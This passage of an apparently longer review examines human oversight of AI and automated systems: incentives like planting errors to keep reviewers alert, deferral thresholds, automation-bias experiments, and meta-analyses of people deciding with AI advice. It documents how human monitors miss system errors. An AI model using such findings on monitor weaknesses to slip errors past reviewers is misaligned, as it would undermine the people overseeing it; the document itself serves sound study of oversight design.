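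Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The agency secretly replaces the system's output with a wrong one in a small share of cases whose right answer it knows, and pays the official a bonus for each planted error they correct. The incentive then depends on how many errors the agency plants, however accurate the system becomes. If the agency plants errors in 5% of cases and pays 8 units for each correction, the official again chooses a 40% catch rate. The bonuses average only 0.16 units per case, because the agency no longer pays for what the system got right.

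The planted errors must look like the system's real mistakes, or officials will learn to spot them. Reusing past mistakes solves this if the agency has recorded enough of them. The reviewers in this model also never change a correct output to a wrong one, which is a more serious gap. Real officials who earn a bonus for every planted error they catch have a reason to override more often, and the first table shows how much harm that can do. The agency would also need to score their decisions on outputs known to be correct. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data but simulated the reviewers' effort, so the results don't show how people would respond to the scheme.

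Paying supervisors also doesn't remove the limits on their attention, since even motivated supervisors can review only so many cases (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). Suppose an agency receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, and better screening cuts its error rate in half. It would still approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Sending only some cases to a person

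According to Wharton's summary, review becomes cheaper when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Deferral builds on this idea by choosing the cases that reach a person. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The system gives each case an answer and a confidence score.
2. The organisation uses past cases with known answers to choose a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the system's answer stands. Otherwise a person decides.

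Some breast-screening services use a more cautious version, in which a radiologist still reads every scan and the AI's score determines whether a second radiologist reads it too.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether accuracy improved when people judged the cases an AI fact-checker was least confident about. The study, at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 AI-written sentences that might contain factual errors. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving people those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences over the AI alone. The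 researchers chose the threshold from the results on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be somewhat smaller.

The break-even condition explains why this can work even though people are less accurate overall. The AI is wrong on 39.5% of the deferred sentences. At that error rate, someone with a 40% catch rate could wrongly change up to 26% of the AI's correct answers before doing net harm. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the limit would be 2.1%.

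A threshold helps only if low confidence picks out cases that the AI gets wrong and people get right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) applied the method to questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect sorting would have raised accuracy by 8.9 points. But the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, and people recruited online, so specialists working with a current model might get different results.

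Confidence thresholds also don't account for the person's abilities. A claim that is hard for the system may be even harder for the official. Learning to defer addresses this by training a second model on past cases for which the agency has the right answer, the system's answer and a person's answer. For each new case, the model estimates whether the system or the official is more likely to be right. If the system has a 70% chance and the official has a 60% chance, the system decides the case despite its low confidence. If the chances are 90% and 97%, the official decides it, unless the agency thinks a gain of seven percentage points isn't worth the official's time.

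Most such methods assume that people's accuracy stays the same whatever the system sends or shows them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how it changes. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by following it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to automate those cases and send the uncertain ones to people. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to predict the accuracy of five policies, and the accuracies measured in a second experiment were all within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

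The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. An August 2026 version of the paper recalculates the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol. That policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI. The calculation assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produces it. Amin and colleagues object that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI share evidence. The participants were also laypeople checking public statements, who had less private information than an official who has met the claimant.

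Before automating any cases, an organisation has to show that the system is reliable enough on them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a method that releases as many AI answers as possible while keeping their error rate under a set limit, and proves that this requires a minimum amount of checking by experts. By basic statistics, experts would have to check about 300 randomly chosen released answers and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong.

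### Sending only some questions to a person

An agency can also divide a single case between a person and an AI. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, assume that an AI scores every factor in a decision and a person has time to judge only a few. For each factor, their rule multiplies how much of the human judgement the AI's score fails to predict by how strongly that unpredicted part affects the outcome. The person judges the factors with the highest products. If the AI is always too harsh about medical evidence but ranks claimants correctly, the person can add little by judging that evidence, because the agency can adjust for the harshness. The person can add much more if the AI gives nearly everyone the same score.

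Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and divided each review into ten aspects. They tried to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper. Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's assessments alone were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements on all ten (0.481). The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the rigour of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance.

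The formula never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it and it therefore explained little of the variation in scores. The same would happen to any rare but serious consideration, such as a sign that a claimant's signature is forged. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always give such factors to a person, even when the formula does not select them, and found that protecting ethics in this way hardly affected accuracy.

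Another AI extracted the experiment's "human" judgements from existing written reviews, with no new human reviewers involved. Because the same reviews accompanied the scores, the scores were easier to predict. When the researchers instead used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, the three aspects still gave most of the benefit of all ten. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce reviewers' past decisions, including any bias against unusual ideas.

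### What the models assume

All of these calculations need a right answer to compare each decision with. Jain and colleagues could compare each sentence with a verdict from high-quality raters. A benefit agency has appeal rulings only for people who appealed, and two experienced officials may disagree about the other cases. If the agency treats its own past decisions as correct, it will count a false override when an official departs from an old mistake.

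The models also require agreement on how much weight to give each outcome. The ten-to-one ratio that made review of the 1% system worthwhile was an assumption, and a claimants' charity and a finance ministry would probably choose different numbers. The models can show where the choice of ratio matters, but not which ratio to use.

Finally, the models usually treat error and catch rates as stable. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food benefit programme, shows how much results can depend on the share of errors that staff correct. In one arrangement, staff reviewed only the cases that an AI flagged. If they corrected 60% of the real errors in those cases, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. If they corrected all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised these figures to 24 and 27.

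*Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so catch rates may also fall as systems improve and their errors become rarer. In the example with the 1% system and ten-to-one costs, review stops being worthwhile once the catch rate drops below about 30%. Practice can change the rates too. Jain and colleagues found that as their raters gained experience, AI assistance that had helped them stopped helping, and some kinds made them less accurate. An agency that measured its officials' performance only when it introduced the system could be relying on outdated figures.

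## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

A person's other duties partly determine how many of a system's errors they catch. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor the system and handle emergencies, but takes away the practice they need to do both. The examples came from process plants and flight decks, but the argument applies to anyone who supervises a machine and may have to take over from it.

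### Bainbridge's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the process for a long time may handle it like a novice.
2. Knowledge fades too. People build it by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the monitors of 1983 were living off skills from their years as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.
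3. A monitor lacks a feel for the present state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. In an emergency nobody has that time.
4. Nobody can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
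5. A monitor can't check a computer that weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can. The most the monitor can do is ask whether its decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the company chose to replace.

In an emergency, the remedy is probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

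Skills fade over months or years, so the evidence on skill loss comes mainly from people at work. Laboratory sessions of an hour or two can test the other parts of the argument.

### Watching for something rare

The half-hour limit goes back to experiments that Mackworth published in 1948, after the Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem. In the clock test, which stood in for a radar screen, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the next hour and a half. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Performance also declined on a simulated air traffic display with 16 targets, where 26 men and 26 women took longer to notice changes as a two-hour session went on.

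Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". This claim is stronger than his result, since a 10% drop leaves most of a watcher's performance intact. Mackworth's watchers also had nothing else to do and no machine to rely on.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants do other flying tasks in a simulation while an automatic system looked for faults and sometimes missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

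That last result suggests that the busy participants could see the failures but had moved their attention to work that seemed to need it more. This is reasonable until the automation fails, and an official with a long queue of claims is in the same position.

Unpredictable failures seem to keep people alert, which supports the proposal by Yin and colleagues to plant errors in an official's work. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. This objection is weaker if the agency reveals each planted error afterwards, since the official can then tell planted errors from real ones.

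### When the aid is silent or wrong

Researchers call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because an automated aid failed to report it. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on both errors in 1999, and the details are in Skitka's report for NASA, in *Automation*.

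Eighty students did a simulated flying task for a little over an hour. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

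Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They therefore caught about 59% of the events the aid missed and 35% of its wrong instructions, although the correct answer was on the screen every time.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented this gap as a warning for cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If people kept responding at these rates and all events were equally serious, the aid would stop helping once it failed on more than about 20% of events.

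Excessive trust doesn't explain the errors well, because the students estimated that the aid reported events correctly about 81% of the time, and it actually did so 94% of the time. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The aid also didn't lighten the work, since students with and without it rated the task equally difficult and followed the target equally well.

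Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference to how often students followed wrong instructions or missed events when the aid was silent. Neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who had learned about these two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events as the others.

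The EU AI Act includes similar remedies. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias and that two people verify a biometric match. The experiment modestly supports the awareness rule. Its results apply less directly to double checking, because the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and did not have to verify each instruction separately. Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their review of the wider research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that experts are prone to it too.

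### Taking over after a failure

A person who notices a failure may still be slow to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) explained such delays through situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A nurse with good situation awareness sees a patient's blood pressure falling, suspects internal bleeding and expects to need a surgeon soon.

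In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, students made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field. How much control the students had varied by condition. After the expert system failed, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, and the amount of control a student had kept made an important difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation had turned the students from active decision-makers into passive recipients. A laboratory session is too short for much skill to fade, so the result supports Bainbridge's point about losing the feel for a process more than her point about losing the ability to run it.

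In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) looked for the stage at which automation starts to cause problems. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and had to diagnose and repair its faults. One group worked without help. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had one that also recommended a repair, and a fourth had one that also carried out the repair once the student approved it.

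All the aids improved performance when they worked. After an aid broke down, only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs had difficulty returning to manual work. The type of aid made little difference to automation bias, here the tendency to accept a wrong diagnosis. Limiting a system to diagnosis may therefore keep people in practice at acting without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

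Manzey and his co-authors also describe a contrary result from 2002 by Lorenz and colleagues, who used much the same task. One group had an aid that acted unless they vetoed it, and the other had to carry out the actions themselves. The veto group recovered better from a breakdown and had apparently spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But the veto came with a fixed time limit, so the groups were under different time pressure and are hard to compare.

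### Does more automation make failures worse?

Single experiments kept disagreeing in this way. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, take issue with the main attempt to settle the matter, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It worked like this:

1. Rank the conditions within each experiment by their degree of automation, with manual work lowest.
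2. Rank the same conditions by how people performed, and count any that did not differ significantly as tied.
3. Calculate how closely the two rankings agree, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no pattern.
4. Average the results across experiments.

If the most automated of three systems beats the other two and those tie, for example, tau is 0.82. The averages were as follows.

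| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | 0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance when the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. The association with workload was too weak to rule out chance. Performance after a return to manual control declined in five experiments, showed no clear effect in three and improved in one.

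The method does not account for the size of effects, so a half-second delay and a wrecked spacecraft can produce the same tau. It also counts a real difference as a tie when the experiment was too small to detect it. The awareness figure combines answers to direct questions about what people knew with errors such as following wrong advice, so some of the "lost awareness" may just be the errors that awareness was supposed to explain.

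The meta-analysis is best known for the boundary it drew between automation that helps people analyse information and automation that helps them choose an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, people who had help choosing an action tended to perform better in routine conditions (tau = 0.68) but worse when they had to return to manual control (tau = −0.90). Its practical advice was to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

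The figure of −0.90 rests on little evidence, since only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from Manzey's group. In the space capsule experiment, problems began when the aid carried out repairs, one stage later than the proposed boundary. There is reasonable evidence that keeping people active helps them recover, but it doesn't establish the point at which they become too passive.

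The meta-analysis also found no safe intermediate level of automation, since each increase seemed to bring both a gain and a risk. This casts doubt on the popular compromise of using intermediate levels to keep operators involved and aware, which Endsley and Kaber discuss in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). By the meta-analysis's scoring, their experiment linked more automation with better awareness (0.60) and almost no change in return-to-manual performance (0.03).

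### Do the results hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who design and test control rooms for complex plants, object that most of the 18 experiments tested students on tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only four used other participants. They compare these experiments with one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures.

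| Participants and task | Routine performance with more automation | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, outside their own speciality | Worse | No data | No difference |
| Military personnel controlling several drones in futuristic scenarios | No difference | No data | No difference |
| Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
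| Airline pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft | Better | No data | No data |
| Licensed nuclear operators | No difference | No data | Better |

These five experiments show little sign of the lumberjack effect. More automation helped routine performance in only one of them, and it greatly improved the nuclear operators' awareness. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured the fall in performance after a breakdown, which is the important part of the claim. It found no significant difference, but one such result can't show that experts are immune to the effect.

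The table also understates what happened to the pilots. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave some of them an aid that identified where ice was forming and others an aid that also recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues, both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots without any aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response. This is evidence of automation bias in professionals, and it supports placing the boundary between analysing and choosing.

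Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, Endsley's co-author, and this account of Kaber's views comes from their article. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results and that the field should study more realistic work. Kaber still wanted to refine the levels, because designers find them useful and have nothing better, and pointed out that the car industry had adopted its own scale. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that 65 years of imprecise predictions were a reason to consider dropping the idea. They cited airlines that had defined rigid levels for their pilots and then abandoned them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that do not fit a single scale.

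Kaber's defence of levels of automation works if the levels are treated as a vocabulary, which can be useful even if it predicts nothing. The lumberjack effect is still a hypothesis for hospitals and control rooms, and someone would have to test it with the people who work there.

### Partly automated cars

Driving gives researchers many more participants who already know the task. In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partly automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

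Drivers with automation looked away from the road more than drivers without it, by 0.51 on a standard scale where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. They also did more side tasks, such as texting, by 0.28, but most of that difference came from three groups of simulator drivers. On real roads, the difference in side tasks was 0.11, which could be chance. Mental workload was practically the same with and without automation (a difference of 0.04).

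Vasta and Biondi found signs that positive results on workload and side tasks were more likely to be published, but no such signs for results on where drivers looked, so the shift of gaze is their firmest finding. It fits the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people with something else to do stopped watching a dependable system. It also counts against the common hope that relieving people of the controls frees them to supervise. The analysis excluded studies that measured only takeovers, so it can't show how well these drivers would respond to a failure.

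*The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, that tested drivers' responses. About once every three minutes, something happened that the automation couldn't handle. Drivers reacted quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian stepping out or the car ahead braking, but often failed to react when the automation switched off while the car was moving slowly. In the first experiment, for instance, the car slowed down for a red light and would then roll through it unless the driver braked. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of failure and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

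### Staged failures and rare ones

Failures every three minutes, or about every five and a half minutes as with the aid in Skitka's experiment, are far more frequent than in ordinary work. An official who spends 20 minutes on each claim, using a system that is wrong on 1% of them, would encounter one error in about 33 hours of reading.

Researchers stage failures because rare ones produce too little data. If 20 people each meet one failure and ten miss it, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With six failures each, the researchers have 120 observations, and they can show every participant the same failures under controlled conditions. These experiments are therefore good for comparing designs and finding causes. When Skitka's students missed more events with an aid than without one, the aid was almost certainly the cause.

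The rates don't transfer so easily to real work. Frequent failures probably make people more careful than they would be on the job. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does, so a participant who has experienced one staged failure is no longer a typical user of a dependable system. De Winter and colleagues note that drivers using automation who face only one critical event in a session have responded much later than manual drivers. In a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed just before a curve while the drivers were busy with a task on a display, and all of them left the road.

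Other differences raise the error rate in the laboratory. Students have little training and nothing at stake, whereas a pilot has years of practice and wants to land safely. An official who meets one error a week may be less alert than a student who meets one every few minutes, but also knows far more about claims. Laboratory experiments can't show which difference matters more, so an agency shouldn't assume that its officials will catch 35% of errors because students did.

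The experimenter also decides in advance what will go wrong and what counts as the right response. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that real systems work largely because people adapt to conditions designers did not imagine. They describe anaesthetists who reconfigured a new monitoring system before every heart operation because its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. A test that counts only missed alarms and wrong button presses cannot measure this kind of adaptation.

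## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

An official who signs benefit decisions accepts or rejects a system's recommendations one at a time, rather than watching a machine for faults. Experiments on this kind of work usually give people a set of cases with known answers and compare up to three scores: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice.

### Who is better alone

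Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effects, because many experiments tested several designs or measured performance in several ways.

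Hedges' g measures each effect as the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it.

| Person with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
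| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that create content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, AI advice improved people's work (augmentation), but people with AI advice did not outperform the better of the person or the AI alone (synergy). An organisation that cared only about these scores would have done better to use whichever was better alone. The figure for creating content, such as writing a text or making an image, comes from only 34 effects and could be due to chance. The combination did worse on choices from a fixed set of options, such as granting or refusing a claim.

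In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average loss therefore applies mostly to that arrangement and is little evidence about other ways to combine people and AI. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but it is based on four effects and could easily be due to chance.

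In one experiment in the collection, the result reversed when the researchers changed only the task. They kept the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 bird images to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. In every 100 hotel reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at sensing when to trust the AI. Someone who is close to guessing whether a review is fake has no good way to tell which of the AI's verdicts are wrong. Amin and colleagues' model of shared evidence suggests another possibility,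 that people noticed features of the birds that the AI had missed.

The results of the 106 experiments also varied far more than chance would produce, so −0.23 does not predict the result at any particular hospital or agency. Small experiments tended to report larger augmentation, a sign that researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished, so 0.64 may be too high. The loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

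### Experiments with language models

Most of those systems were older kinds of AI that classified images or predicted outcomes. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments with generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and found almost the same pattern. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53). Where an experiment also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that loss to −0.20.

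The finding on synergy is based on only 171 effects, fewer than one in ten, because most experimenters still don't report how the AI performs alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different company agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways too.

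In some experiments, people working with a language model do better than the model alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o solved more problems than GPT-4o did by itself. Access to GPT-4o raised people's performance by an average of 24 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 16. The large gap between the two models shrank when people worked with them. The people who collaborated well drew information out of the model and checked it for errors, rather than just accepting or rejecting a finished answer. But in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), where teams assessed whether social science research could be reproduced, teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI but no better than teams without AI.

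### Radiologists who ignore good advice and follow bad advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

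When the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, they gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves, a mistake called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these two mistakes, a hospital should usually send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs, also found that participants gave too little weight to an AI that was often more accurate than they were.

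An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues seems to show the opposite problem. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

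| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the radiologists' catch rate. The middle column is their false-override rate, the share of right suggestions they rejected, which was about a fifth in every group. Experience more than doubled the catch rate and barely changed the false-override rate. By the break-even condition, even the very experienced group would improve a system only if it was wrong in more than about 28% of cases. These figures can't be used to estimate how much harm the errors would do, because a rating that is one step off may make no difference to the patient.

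### How the same people can do both

The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on AI advice by following a single fixed habit. For example, a doctor might always average their own estimate of the chance of disease with the AI's, and treat the patient if the result is above 50%.

| Patient | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 30% | 95% | 62.5% | Treats a healthy patient (over-reliance) |
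| Ill | 10% | 80% | 45% | Fails to treat an ill patient (under-reliance) |

If the doctor gave the AI 70% of the weight, the estimate for the ill patient would rise to 59%, and the doctor would rightly treat them but would still treat the healthy patient too. If the doctor gave the AI only 20% of the weight, the estimate for the healthy patient would fall to 43%, and the doctor would rightly not treat them but would still miss the disease in the ill patient. Making staff generally more trusting or more suspicious of the AI therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the doctor needs some clue about which of the AI's estimates is wrong.

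An average over many cases can hide both errors. A hospital that found its radiologists performed no better or worse with AI might conclude that they were ignoring it, when it was improving their decisions for some patients and worsening them about as much for others.

### Doctors and GPT-4

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that tested a language model as an adviser to doctors. Fifty doctors, 24 of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use the usual reference sources, and the researchers randomly chose which doctors could also use GPT-4. The researchers graded the doctors' reasoning, including which diagnoses they considered, what evidence they gave for and against each, and what they would do next.

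The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial was too small to rule out either benefit or harm from access, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 8 points. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also exploratory. But a 16-point gap is hard to dismiss, and it means that doctors with access to a better reasoner did not use most of its advantage.

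One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model. According to *From Tool to Teammate*, Goh's team discussed this possibility and called for better ways for doctors and language models to interact. Another trial suggests that the task also matters. In that trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five cases, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (plausible range 2.7 to 10.2). The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so the extra thinking may account for part of the gain.

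GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are out of date. But as models improve, doctors could fall further behind the models advising them if they still use only the same small share of the advice.

### An adviser that gets worse

Hospitals also rely on doctors to notice when an AI system malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors.

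The experiment, whose data come from 2023 and 2024, worked as follows:

1. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests.
2. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten.
3. The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that it got nine right in the first block, then six, then five, then none.
4. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something had failed.
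5. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others first recorded their own classification, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.

In the first block, participants got 81% right, compared with the AI's 90%. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, they got 58% right. Because there were only two options, this means they caught 58% of the AI's errors. Tossing a coin would have caught 50% on average.

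In the last block, participants who judged first ended with 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first were expected to do better, since committing to an answer should make it easier to spot the AI's bad answers. Instead, they lost accuracy by giving up right answers when the AI contradicted them, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Their unaided classifications had not become measurably less accurate over the four blocks.

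Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the group that judged first, participants lost confidence in their own classifications sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt their own hearing before they doubted the AI. Doubting themselves first would be reasonable if the figure were true, and hospitals have good reason to give their staff such figures, but it becomes dangerous when the figure is out of date.

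The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the result, and the mismatched traces could themselves have confused the doctors. Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Still, in the three later blocks the doctors did worse with the AI than without it, so their checking did not fully undo the harm from its advice.

### What the label "AI" changes

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people treat a recommendation differently simply because it comes from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, they asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each check the mark on one student exercise. The mark was always 5 out of 10, but some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and the others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an algorithm. A list beside the exercise stated which of the five answers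 were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark.

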